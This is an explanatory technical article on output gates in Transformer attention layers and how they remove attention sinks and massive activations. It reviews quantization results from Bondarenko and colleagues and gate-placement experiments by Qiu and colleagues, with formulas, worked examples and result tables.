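# Output gating in attention layers and the removal of massive activations

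## What are attention sinks and massive activations, and what is an output gate?

An output gate is a small learned component in the attention layers of a language model. For every token of the text (a word or a piece of one), it computes one or more numbers between 0 and 1, and the layer multiplies the results of its attention heads by these numbers. To store models in fewer bits, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, used such gates to remove outliers, values far larger than the network's other numbers. They hypothesized that heads need an easy way to do nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants at Alibaba's Qwen team. Their best gated models predicted text slightly better than ordinary ones and largely lacked two known oddities, attention sinks and massive activations. Both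 involve how a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes numbers from layer to layer.

### The residual stream and normalization

A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. In a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters the list has 4,096 entries, or dimensions, and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an output and adds it, so the hidden state is a running sum, known as the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one such step as

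H_next = H + F(RMSNorm(H))

where H holds the hidden states of all tokens, one per row, and F is the block. This arrangement, in which the model normalizes what a block reads but leaves the stream itself alone, goes by the name "pre-norm". It means that a very large number, once a block has added it, stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative.

RMSNorm divides a hidden state h by its root-mean-square size and then scales each dimension by a learned weight g:

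RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Normalization divides every entry by the same root mean square, so one large entry shrinks all the others. For example, if the hidden state is (1, 1, 1, 100) and every weight in g is 1, the root mean square is about 50 and the normalized state is about (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2). If the last entry were also 1, normalization would leave all four entries unchanged.

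### One attention head

An attention block runs several heads in parallel, 32 of them in the Llama-style model. Let X be the normalized hidden states. A head multiplies X by three learned matrices,

Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V

which gives each token a query, a key and a value, vectors of perhaps 128 numbers. The query of token i and the key of token j yield a score, their dot product divided by the square root of the vector length:

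s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights mix the values:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Both sums run over token i and the tokens before it, so that the model can't use the later tokens it is learning to predict. The vector y_i is called the attention output, or SDPA (scaled dot-product attention) output. The block then concatenates the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream.

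Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the attention weights are positive and add up to one. A head must therefore always attend somewhere. Lowering all the scores by the same amount does not change the weights. The head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can be small only if some of those vectors are small or cancel each other out.

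### Three kinds of outlier

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, coined the term for the first few tokens of a text, which every later token can attend to. In the ungated 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, the first token drew 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Sinks depend little on the content of the text. When Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, fed random tokens to LLaMA3-8B, 91% of its heads still had a sink at the first token, compared with 99% on natural text. They also found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it contributes little to the output. Its key is also small, but it gets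 a high attention score because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

Attention sinks arise at least partly because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with an attention function that leaves out this normalization, and no sinks appeared. Xiao and colleagues made a milder change, training a 160-million-parameter model with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator so that the weights could sum to less than one. This eased the problem, but the model still used initial tokens as sinks.

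Massive activations are single entries of the residual stream with unusually large magnitudes. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual criterion, a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median 0.2. At most four of some 40,000 entries qualified, all of them in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting these four to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss, where lower is better) from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their average over 100 texts instead left it at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these values as constants, which carry almost no information about the particular text.

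Massive activations and attention sinks often fall on the same tokens, and the normalization step explains how one can support the other. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined in 2026, one or two early blocks add the extreme values and late blocks cancel them. In between, RMSNorm shrinks everything else in those hidden states, so that they come out nearly identical whichever token they belong to. Their keys are then nearly constant as well, which gives a head a fixed target for its queries. The link is not a necessary one, since models with a different normalization kept their sinks without the extreme values. (The "gating channel" that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe is a different thing from an output gate. It is a dimension in the input of a feed-forward block whose value decides whether a massive activation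 arises.)

A residual sink is a fixed dimension of the residual stream whose value is unusually large for most tokens. The name comes from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026); earlier papers called these dimensions "outlier features". In 2024, Sun and colleagues counted 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which coincided with a dimension that held massive activations. But in Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 is large for most tokens and also exceeds 1,000 at the first token. To tell which kind of outlier a dimension holds, one has to check its values across all tokens.

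| | Where it appears | At which tokens | In which dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | Attention weights of a head | One or a few, usually the first | Does not apply |
| Massive activation | Residual stream | A few, often the same as the sinks | A few fixed ones |
| Residual sink | Residual stream | Most | A few fixed ones |

### How researchers measure them

The simplest measure of attention sinks is the share of attention on the first token, averaged over heads and layers. Another measure, the sink ratio, is the proportion of heads that have a sink. Gu and colleagues average the weight that a head gives to the first token over all positions in a 64-token text, and count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds 0.3. The ratio therefore ignores how far a head is above or below the threshold. They acknowledge that no principle determines this threshold, and they fix the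 length because longer texts tend to lower the ratio. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues keeps the threshold and the length but accepts a sink anywhere in the first half of the text. Its ordinary 7-billion-parameter model has a sink ratio of 46.0%. This is a proportion of heads, so it is not comparable with the 46.7% reported by Qiu and colleagues, which is a proportion of attention.

Maximum activation is the largest magnitude in the residual stream. The papers also calculate this differently. Qiu and colleagues take the maximum of each layer and average over layers, which gives 1,053 for their ungated model. Sun and colleagues report the peak magnitude, which is 3,818 for their ungated model. Neither number can substitute for a measure of attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues switched off weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the peak rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio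 fell to 33.8%.

Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average second power, and it is about 3 for normally distributed values. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compute it over the dimensions of one token at a time. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, first take the root mean square of each dimension over all tokens. Their version ranges from 1, when all dimensions are equally large, to the number of dimensions, when a single one dominates. A dimension with a massive activation of 2,000 at one token in 4,096 and zero elsewhere has a root mean square of about 31, the same as a dimension with a residual sink of 31 at every token. The second version of kurtosis therefore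 does not distinguish the two, whereas the token-by-token version does. Kurtosis has also proved useful as a warning sign. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) documents a failed training run, with much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, in which kurtosis behaved abnormally long before the loss diverged.

### Why outliers matter

Massive activations most directly affect low-bit storage. Quantization replaces each number with a small integer times a shared step size, and the largest number sets the step. If LLaMA2-7B's hidden states shared a single 8-bit scale, the top value of 2,622 would force a step of about 21, and all but the hundred or so largest of the 40,000 entries would round to zero. With 4 bits, all but the four massive activations would round to zero. Practical schemes use finer scales, for example one per token. A massive activation then reduces precision only for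 its own token, but a residual sink still does so for nearly every token. Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic has a milder version of this problem. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers around 2,600 are 16 apart, so adding 5 to such an entry may not change it. Outliers also distort analyses of hidden states. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two hidden states, depends mostly on their largest entries. Sun and colleagues found values close to 1 among tokens with massive activations, although the same tokens had differed before the extreme values appeared.

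### The output gate

The gate that Qiu and colleagues studied in 2025 has the formula

Y' = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

A gate can be placed at several points in an attention layer. An output gate scales the attention output, Y, by sigmoid(XW) before the output projection. X is the normalized hidden state that the attention block also reads, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Row i of X determines how row i of Y is scaled, so the gate is query-dependent, meaning that it depends on the token doing the attending and not on the tokens it attends to.

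A head-wise gate computes one number per head, while an element-wise gate computes one for each dimension of the head's output. In Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model, where heads have 128 dimensions, head-wise gates added 1.6 million parameters and element-wise gates added 201 million. Qiu and colleagues report that gating increased running time by less than 2%.

A head with two dimensions shows what each version does. Suppose that the current token can attend to two tokens, with scores of 1.1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their value vectors are (2, −4) and (6, 4), the attention output is

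0.75 × (2, −4) + 0.25 × (6, 4) = (3, −2)

If the head-wise gate computes −2.2 for this token, the sigmoid turns that into about 0.1, and the output becomes (0.3, −0.2), a tenth as long and in the same direction. An element-wise gate might compute 2.2 for the first dimension and −2.2 for the second, which gives factors of about 0.9 and 0.1 and an output of (2.7, −0.2). The second dimension shrinks much more than the first, so the direction changes too. The attention weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases because the gate acts after the softmax.

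Without a gate, no choice of weights on these two tokens would bring the output near zero. The shortest possible output is (3.2, −1.6), which is barely shorter than the original. An attention sink solves this problem. If we add a third token with the value vector (0, 0) and a score of about 3.6, it takes nine tenths of the weight, and the other two tokens split the remaining tenth in the same proportion as before. The output is again (0.3, −0.2), just as with the head-wise gate. In a trained model, sink tokens have small but nonzero value vectors, so the match is only approximate.

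## How did a gate first come to be used against outliers?

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of Qualcomm AI Research came to the gate while trying to make Transformers whose weights and activations both fit in 8 bits (W8A8), because integer arithmetic uses less energy than floating-point arithmetic. Outliers made this difficult, since covering them makes the quantization steps too coarse and cutting them off damages values that the model relies on. Earlier methods left the outliers in place and adapted the quantization to them, for example with finer scales, more bits for the largest values or further training. In *Quantizable Transformers*, they looked for the reason networks learn outliers and then changed the attention layer to remove that cause.

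### Outliers at punctuation marks and background patches

They began with BERT-base, a language model with 109 million parameters that reads text in both directions. After fine-tuning it on a dataset of sentence pairs, they recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 of the model's 12. These outliers occurred in only seven of the 768 dimensions. More than 97% of them fell on delimiters: full stops, commas and the special token that BERT uses to separate sentences.

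Bondarenko and colleagues found the most outliers in dimension 180, so they examined the third attention head, to which they assigned dimensions 128 to 191. This assignment is loose because a head's query, key and value matrices take all 768 dimensions as input. On many texts, the head put nearly all its attention on delimiters. The delimiters had small value vectors, so the product of weight and value was close to zero. Bondarenko and colleagues call this a "no-op", meaning that the head adds almost nothing to the current token's representation. On other texts, the head put some of its attention on ordinary tokens and the rest on delimiters, producing a partial update. Clark and colleagues had already interpreted attention to delimiters as a no-op in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), and the Qualcomm study connected this pattern to outliers.

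ViT-S/16, a vision Transformer with 22 million parameters that treats each 16-by-16-pixel patch of an image as a token, showed a similar pattern. More than 99% of its outliers fell into ten dimensions, mostly at uninformative patches in the background and near the edges. A head in the following layer directed most of its attention to the same patches. Their value vectors were clearly smaller than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that the model's small size or shorter training may explain the difference.

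Later work on larger vision encoders confirms that a few such tokens can greatly reduce accuracy under quantization. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), ordinary 8-bit quantization reduced the accuracy of DINOv2-B/14 from 83.26% to 19.20%, but with separate scales for the outlier tokens it was 76.58%. The loss was smaller for SigLIP-B/16, which fell from 76.05% to 69.71% with ordinary quantization.

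### From doing nothing to extreme values

Bondarenko and colleagues explain the outliers with a hypothesis in four steps:

1. To leave a token unchanged, some heads put most of their attention on a fixed set of tokens that carry little information, such as delimiters or background patches. The model can learn to give these tokens small value vectors.
2. Softmax gives the remaining tokens weights near zero only if the scores are far apart. A weight of exactly zero would require an infinite gap.
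3. Layer normalization (LayerNorm, a relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean) shrinks large entries before attention scores arise from them. The feed-forward block of the previous layer must therefore produce a very large value for enough of it to survive.
4. Because softmax never reaches zero, the training gradient keeps pushing the scores apart. The outliers grow for as long as training continues.

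The gap that step 2 requires depends on the length of the text. Suppose that a head can attend to 4,096 tokens. One is a sink with a value vector of zero and a score of z, and all the others have a score of 0. The share of attention that stays off the sink is

4095 / (4095 + e^z)

For this share to be 1%, e^z must be 99 × 4,095 = 405,405, so z is about 12.9. An output gate has the same effect on the head's output when it multiplies it by 0.01:

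1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 0.01, which gives x = −ln 99 ≈ −4.6

The gate needs this input at any text length, but the required sink score rises with length because the sink has to outweigh all the other tokens together. A score of about 9.4 would be enough at 128 tokens, the length at which Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT, and each doubling of the length adds about 0.7 to the score required.

A proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) makes the relationship between the two exact. If a softmax includes a sink with score b and a value of zero, the other attention weights are the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by

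sigmoid(L − b), with L = ln Σ_j exp(s_j)

where the sum leaves out the sink. In the example, L is ln 4,095, or about 8.3, and b is 12.9, so the sigmoid receives −4.6 and returns 0.01. A sink with a value of zero is therefore a sigmoid gate in its own right. But its setting depends on the scores of all the other tokens, while an explicit gate has an input of its own.

In a head with 128-dimensional queries and keys, a score of 12.9 corresponds to an unscaled dot product of about 146. Two vectors that point in the same direction reach this if their entries are only slightly larger than 1. Step 2 alone therefore does not require activations in the hundreds, and the hypothesis depends on the normalization in step 3 and the continued growth in step 4 to explain them.

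There is some later evidence for step 4, though it has another possible explanation. *S2D* (2026) compares the vision encoders CLIP, SigLIP and the more extensively trained SigLIP2, and finds that outliers become more severe with more extensive pretraining. It attributes them to weight updates that favour certain directions over millions of training steps with AdamW, a common optimizer. The three encoders also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the growth that Bondarenko and colleagues predicted, but not their account of its cause.

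Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, restates the no-op idea as "abstention", the ability of a head to attend to nothing. To test abstention separately, he gave each head an imaginary extra token with a learned score and a value fixed at zero. In models of 10 to 350 million parameters, this reduced validation loss by 0.005 to 0.019, although at the largest size the gain barely exceeded its standard error. Making abstention easier thus seems to help small models a little, even apart from quantization.

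### The gate of 2023

If heads produce outliers because they have no simple way to do nothing, a gate should make the outliers unnecessary. Bondarenko and colleagues replaced the attention formula in every layer with

sigmoid(G(x)) ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where x is the input to the attention layer, d is the size of one head and G is a small learned function. This is a head-wise, query-dependent output gate.

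The basic version of the gate divides the 768 entries of BERT's hidden state into 12 slices of 64, one per head. For each head, a linear layer computes a weighted sum of the slice's entries, using learned weights, and adds a bias. This adds 65 parameters per head, 780 per layer and 9,360 in total, less than 0.009% of the model's size. Each head has its own weights, which are the same at every token position. Bondarenko and colleagues also tried replacing the linear layer with a small neural network with one hidden layer, and tried a version they call "all-heads-linear", in which every gate reads the entire hidden state. This last version is the closest to the head-wise gate that Qiu and colleagues studied two years later.

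The bias determines how open the gates are when training starts. With small initial weights, a bias of 0 gives gate values near 0.5, and a bias of 2.2 gives values near 0.9. Models whose gates started almost fully open were much like ordinary ones, with strong outliers and poor results after quantization. Bondarenko and colleagues suspect that such gates need many training steps to close. Gates that started almost closed suppressed the outliers but damaged the model. A fairly wide range of initial gate values between these extremes worked, from about 0.25 to 0.9 for a six-layer BERT and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the vision Transformer.

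Sigmoid gates on attention outputs already existed for other purposes. Jumper and colleagues (2021) presented the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. According to *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2*, the model's row-wise attention computes a sigmoid gate for every query position, head and channel. The blog post *Inside AlphaFold2* describes the gate as a way to suppress uninformative signals. Wang also traces gates on values and outputs to work on efficient attention from 2021 and 2022.

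### Clipped softmax, the rival remedy

The same study proposed a second method, which changes the softmax and adds no parameters. Clipped softmax replaces the attention weights with

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(s) + γ, 0, 1), with γ ≤ 0 and ζ ≥ 1

The formula stretches the weights from [0, 1] to [γ, ζ], then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.025, every weight below about 0.024 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each about 0.008, so all its weights become zero and it adds nothing, without a sink or a large score. Clipped weights also pass no gradient back, which stops the pressure described in step 4.

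An experiment on BERT tested the two parameters separately. The largest magnitude in the attention layers' output was 735 with ordinary softmax. Clipping only at zero (γ = −0.03) reduced it to 20, whereas clipping only at one (ζ = 1.03) gave 741. This strongly supports the hypothesis, since it links the outliers to ordinary softmax's inability to produce an attention weight of exactly zero.

A suitable γ depends on the length of the text, because the average attention weight falls as the number of tokens rises. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore set γ = −α/T, where T is the maximum length. In tests with a six-layer BERT and lengths from 32 to 256 tokens, values of α between 2 and 4 kept outliers small without much loss of quality.

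### Results with 8-bit quantization

For the main comparison, Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base, ViT-S/16 and OPT-125m (125 million parameters) from scratch, each with two random seeds. They then trained two larger OPT models to see whether the gate still worked. After training, they converted the weights and activations to 8 bits, apart from the final layer of the language models, with no further training to recover lost quality. In the table, the maximum norm is the largest magnitude in the output of the attention layers, averaged over validation data. Quality is perplexity for the language models and accuracy in per cent for ViT. BERT's perplexity is not comparable with OPT's because BERT fills in hidden words, while OPT predicts the next token.

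| Model | Attention | Full-precision quality | Maximum norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125m | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
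| ViT-S/16 | Ordinary | 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24% |
| | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77% |
| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.82% |
| OPT-350m | Ordinary | 13.19 | 253 | 2,689 | 37.52 |
| | Gated | 13.01 | 65.4 | 261 | 14.42 |
| OPT-1.3B | Ordinary | 12.13 | 428 | 2,756 | 989.6 |
| | Gated | 12.21 | 67.2 | 444 | 29.95 |

The gated models have much smaller outliers in every case, and those with up to 350 million parameters lose little quality when quantized. At full precision, the gated models perform about as well as the ordinary ones or slightly better. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that easier no-ops may explain the improvement, but they are cautious because the improvement did not appear with all settings.

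Some of the figures are partly due to other changes. The gate in the BERT row is the small neural network, which increased training time by 28%. The linear gates, which increased it by only about 5%, left maximum norms between 71 and 177 and gave W8A8 perplexities between 4.88 and 5.15. For OPT-125m, the gated run also applied weight decay to the LayerNorm weights. That change alone reduced the ordinary model's maximum norm from 340 to 88, although its W8A8 perplexity worsened to 39.46. Without the extra weight decay, gated models had norms between 33 and 47 and W8A8 perplexities of 16.25 to 16.41, so most of the benefit for quantization comes from the gate.

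The vision result is less clear, because adding a LayerNorm after the first layer prevents most of the accuracy loss from quantization even without a gate. The main results for clipping and gating come from models with this extra LayerNorm. An ordinary ViT with the same LayerNorm reached 79.62% after quantization, and the gate improved on this by only 0.2 percentage points. The gate made a much larger difference in models without the extra LayerNorm, where the better linear gate reached 79.16%, compared with 69.24% for ordinary attention.

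BERT's W8A8 perplexity of 1,294 also makes ordinary attention look worse than it needs to, because it comes from a simple method that sets the range of the weights by their minimum and maximum. When Bondarenko and colleagues stored the weights in 6 bits and chose the range to minimize the squared error, the ordinary model's perplexity was 6.49, despite the fewer bits. They explain that the narrower range indirectly clips the activations by about the right amount. The gated model still did better under the same conditions, at 4.71, but the difference is far smaller than in the table. With 6 bits for both weights and activations, the perplexities were 42.8 for ordinary attention, 6.64 for clipped softmax and 5.90 for the gate. Qiu and colleagues found in 2026 that gated models still lose some accuracy in 4-bit formats.

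Clipped softmax worked best for BERT but failed on OPT-125m. All the clipped OPT models used the extra weight decay on LayerNorm. The one in the table had a somewhat lower maximum norm than an ordinary model trained in the same way and about the same W8A8 perplexity, but its kurtosis was more than nine times as high. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. The reason may be that in a next-token model, the number of tokens a head can attend to depends on the position. The tenth token can attend to only ten, so an even spread gives each a weight of 0.1, far above the cutoff of about 0.023 in that run. At early positions, a head therefore cannot produce zeros simply by spreading its attention.

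This would fit the findings of Liao and Monz (2024) in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* They observed that clipped softmax reduced quality in full precision, contrary to the BERT result above. They then made its normalization independent of sequence length, and the modified version also worked for next-token models. An output gate avoids this problem because its cutoff does not depend on the number of visible tokens.

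The gate performed worst on OPT-1.3B, where quantization increased perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95. That is much better than the 989.6 measured without the gate, but still too high for a usable 8-bit model. The penalty rose with size, from 3% for OPT-125m to 11% for OPT-350m and 145% for OPT-1.3B. The maximum norm was nearly the same in the two larger models, so it does not explain the difference between them, although kurtosis was higher in the largest. Bondarenko and colleagues expected the method to work at larger scales, but the results for their largest model only partly supported this. Both of their methods, clipped softmax and gated attention, nevertheless became standard points of comparison. Qiu and colleagues list them among earlier remedies for attention sinks in their 2025 study of where to place a gate, and *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses them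 as baselines for quantization.

### Adding gates to trained models

All these models had gates from the start of training. Retraining an existing large model to include them would be expensive, so Bondarenko and colleagues tried adding gates to a pretrained OPT-1.3B. They set the initial bias to 0, so that each gate began near 0.5, and multiplied the gate value by 2. This kept the attention output about the same at the first step, and fine-tuning could then gradually open or close the gates. They also added a small penalty on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks to shrink the outliers the model already had.

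After 4,000 steps, the gated model had a perplexity of 29.18, compared with 29.46 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its maximum norm was 50.9 instead of 79.3, and its kurtosis was 665 instead of 2,086. These reductions are clear, but well short of what gates achieve in models trained from scratch. Part of the effect may come from the penalty used with the gated model. There are also no W8A8 results, so the experiment does not show whether the smaller outliers made the model easier to quantize.

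A more recent attempt had worse results. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning of two Qwen3 models with and without added gates. The gated versions did worse on all five benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.45 with gates and 53.61 without, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.66 with gates and 60.09 without. The paper suggests that adding gates so late disrupts what the model has already learned.

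This result may not hold in general. The paper compares the gates with a rival method that it promotes, which masks selected dimensions of the hidden state. Its description of the comparison doesn't give the gates' starting value. A plain sigmoid gate with small weights starts near 0.5, which roughly halves the output of every head from the start. The doubling in the 2023 recipe prevented this. The benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 17.66 on a set of mostly four-option science questions, which is worse than guessing, so fine-tuning may have mainly taught it the answer format. The comparison also covers only accuracy, not outliers or quantization.

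According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), developers cannot insert gates into pretrained models without retraining. It lists gating after pretraining as a topic for future work. Other methods for existing models don't use gates. *S2D* applies selective weight decay during fine-tuning or in a separate step afterwards, and *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* adds prefix tokens to trained vision encoders.

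## Where in the attention layer does a gate help most?

Bondarenko and colleagues gated the attention output so that heads could do nothing. Qiu and colleagues studied gates because of results from their experiments with Switch Heads, a design in which an attention layer holds several alternative value matrices, called experts, and multiplies the result of each active expert by a sigmoid score. Their ordinary model had a perplexity of 6.026. Perplexity fell to 5.870 with eight value experts, two of them active for each token, and to 5.808 with only one expert. With one expert there is no choice to make and the design reduces to a sigmoid gate on the values, so the gate itself seemed to produce the gain.

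Qiu and colleagues compared variants of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. Each feed-forward block has 128 small networks, and each token uses eight of them, so only 2.54 billion parameters are active for each token. Each attention layer has 32 query heads and four sets of keys and values, each shared by eight query heads. They trained every variant on 400 billion tokens with the same learning-rate schedule, then measured perplexity on held-out text that included English, Chinese, computer code and mathematics.

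The figures in this section come from the first version of Qiu and colleagues' paper. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the paper a best paper award in 2025. According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the output gate that Qiu and colleagues found most effective.

### Five positions

For a single head, an output gate with the value g_i for the current token i gives

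o_i = (g_i ⊙ Σ_j a_ij v_j) W_O

Here W_O is the part of the output projection that belongs to the head. A gate on the values acts before the sum, and its factor depends on the attended token j:

o_i = (Σ_j a_ij (g_j ⊙ v_j)) W_O

Gates on the keys or queries change the attention scores instead. A gate in the fifth position comes after the output projection and scales the combined result of all heads. The table compares element-wise sigmoid gates in these positions with the ordinary model and with three larger models without gates. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of an English text, GSM8K contains math word problems, and C-Eval tests knowledge in Chinese.

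| Variant | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 6.026 | 73.07 | 58.79 | 52.92 | 60.26 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 | 5.979 | 73.51 | 59.78 | 52.16 | 62.26 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 73.59 | 58.45 | 53.30 | 59.67 |
| 4 additional experts | 400 | 5.964 | 73.19 | 58.84 | 52.54 | 63.19 |
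| Gate on attention output | 201 | 5.761 | 74.64 | 60.82 | 55.27 | 62.20 |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 74.38 | 59.17 | 53.97 | 61.00 |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 72.88 | 59.18 | 50.49 | 61.74 |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 73.01 | 58.74 | 53.97 | 62.14 |
| Gate after output projection | 100 | 6.017 | 73.32 | 59.41 | 50.87 | 59.43 |

The gate on the attention output lowers perplexity by 0.265 and the gate on the values by 0.206. Each of the other three gates lowers it by less than 0.05. Parameter count does not explain the difference, since 16 additional query heads add as many parameters as the output gate but lower perplexity by only 0.073.

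The benchmark scores show the same trend but are less reliable. The output gate improves on the ordinary model by about 1.6 to 2.4 points on all four tests, although the model with additional experts scores higher still on C-Eval. Qiu and colleagues report one result per variant, without error bars. Their GSM8K score for the value gate is 53.97 in two tables and 51.33 in a third, even though the perplexity is the same in all three. This discrepancy is larger than the value gate's lead over the ordinary model in the first two tables, so perplexity is the better guide to the ranking.

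The earlier example of a head with two visible tokens helps explain why the gate's position matters. The scores were 1.1 and 0, the value vectors were (2, −4) and (6, 4), and the output was (3, −2). A gate of 0.1 on the query reduces the scores to 0.11 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.53 and 0.47, and the output becomes (3.9, −0.2), which is slightly longer than before. Closing a gate on the queries or keys brings the scores closer to zero, which tends to spread attention more evenly, but the weights still add up to one.

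A gate of 0.1 on both values would shrink the output to (0.3, −0.2), just as a gate on the attention output would. But it would also shrink what every other token receives from these two tokens through this head. A value gate can't reduce a token's contribution to one token while preserving its contribution to another.

The gate after the output projection depends on the current token and can shrink the whole layer's contribution. But the output projection has already added the heads together, so the gate can't turn off one head and leave the others on. This gate lowered perplexity by only 0.009, so being able to skip the whole attention layer seems to help very little.

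*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) makes a similar case for networks that apply attention to the nodes of a graph. It considers three positions for the gate and argues that only a gate on the attention output lets a head pass on less without disturbing the attention weights. The other two positions gate the scores, which softmax then renormalizes, or the values, which are then combined in a weighted average.

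### The form of the gate

Qiu and colleagues then varied the gate itself. Unless otherwise marked in the table, each gate multiplies by a sigmoid and has separate values for each head.

| Gate | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, element-wise | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |
| Output, head-wise | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| Output, element-wise, shared by all heads | 201 | 5.801 | 60.06 | 53.15 |
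| Output, element-wise, with SiLU | 201 | 5.822 | 60.49 | 54.59 |
| Output, additive, with SiLU | 201 | 5.821 | 60.06 | 53.30 |
| Values, head-wise | 0.2 | 5.808 | 59.32 | 53.53 |
| Values, element-wise, shared by all heads | 25 | 5.867 | 59.02 | 53.03 |

Of these gates, the head-wise output gate uses its parameters most efficiently. It achieves 88% of the element-wise gate's reduction in perplexity with 1/128 of the parameters. When the gate is applied to the values, the head-wise version even gives slightly lower perplexity than the element-wise one.

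To share a gate across heads, Qiu and colleagues computed the usual gate values for every head and averaged them, so the number of parameters stays at 201 million. They conclude that heads need separate gates, though the evidence that this improves quality is modest. On the attention output, the shared gate's perplexity is only 0.009 higher than the head-wise gate's and its MMLU score is nearly the same, but its GSM8K score is lower. Separate gates make a much larger difference to attention sinks.

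The additive variant is a gate in name only. It adds SiLU(XW) to the attention output, where SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x). Multiplying out the next step shows what this does:

(Y + SiLU(XW)) W_O = YW_O + SiLU(XW) W_O

The second term is a small feed-forward network that takes only the current token as input and shares the attention layer's output projection. It adds to the heads' output without scaling it, yet it achieves 77% of the multiplicative gate's reduction in perplexity.

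SiLU also did worse than the sigmoid as a gate on the attention output. SiLU has no upper limit and can be slightly negative, so it can amplify an output or reverse its sign. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* prefers the sigmoid on the grounds that negative factors can destabilize training and factors with no upper limit no longer represent the proportion of an output that passes.

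*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, argues instead for a gate with no upper limit. One of the models, with 36 billion parameters, uses softplus, a smooth function that is always positive and has no maximum. The first reason given is that a sigmoid gate roughly halves the attention output at first and can never amplify it. The second is a 2023 result by Ma and colleagues that a single gated head can express as much as several ordinary heads, provided the gate equals the ratio of their output to that of the single head, which can exceed 1.

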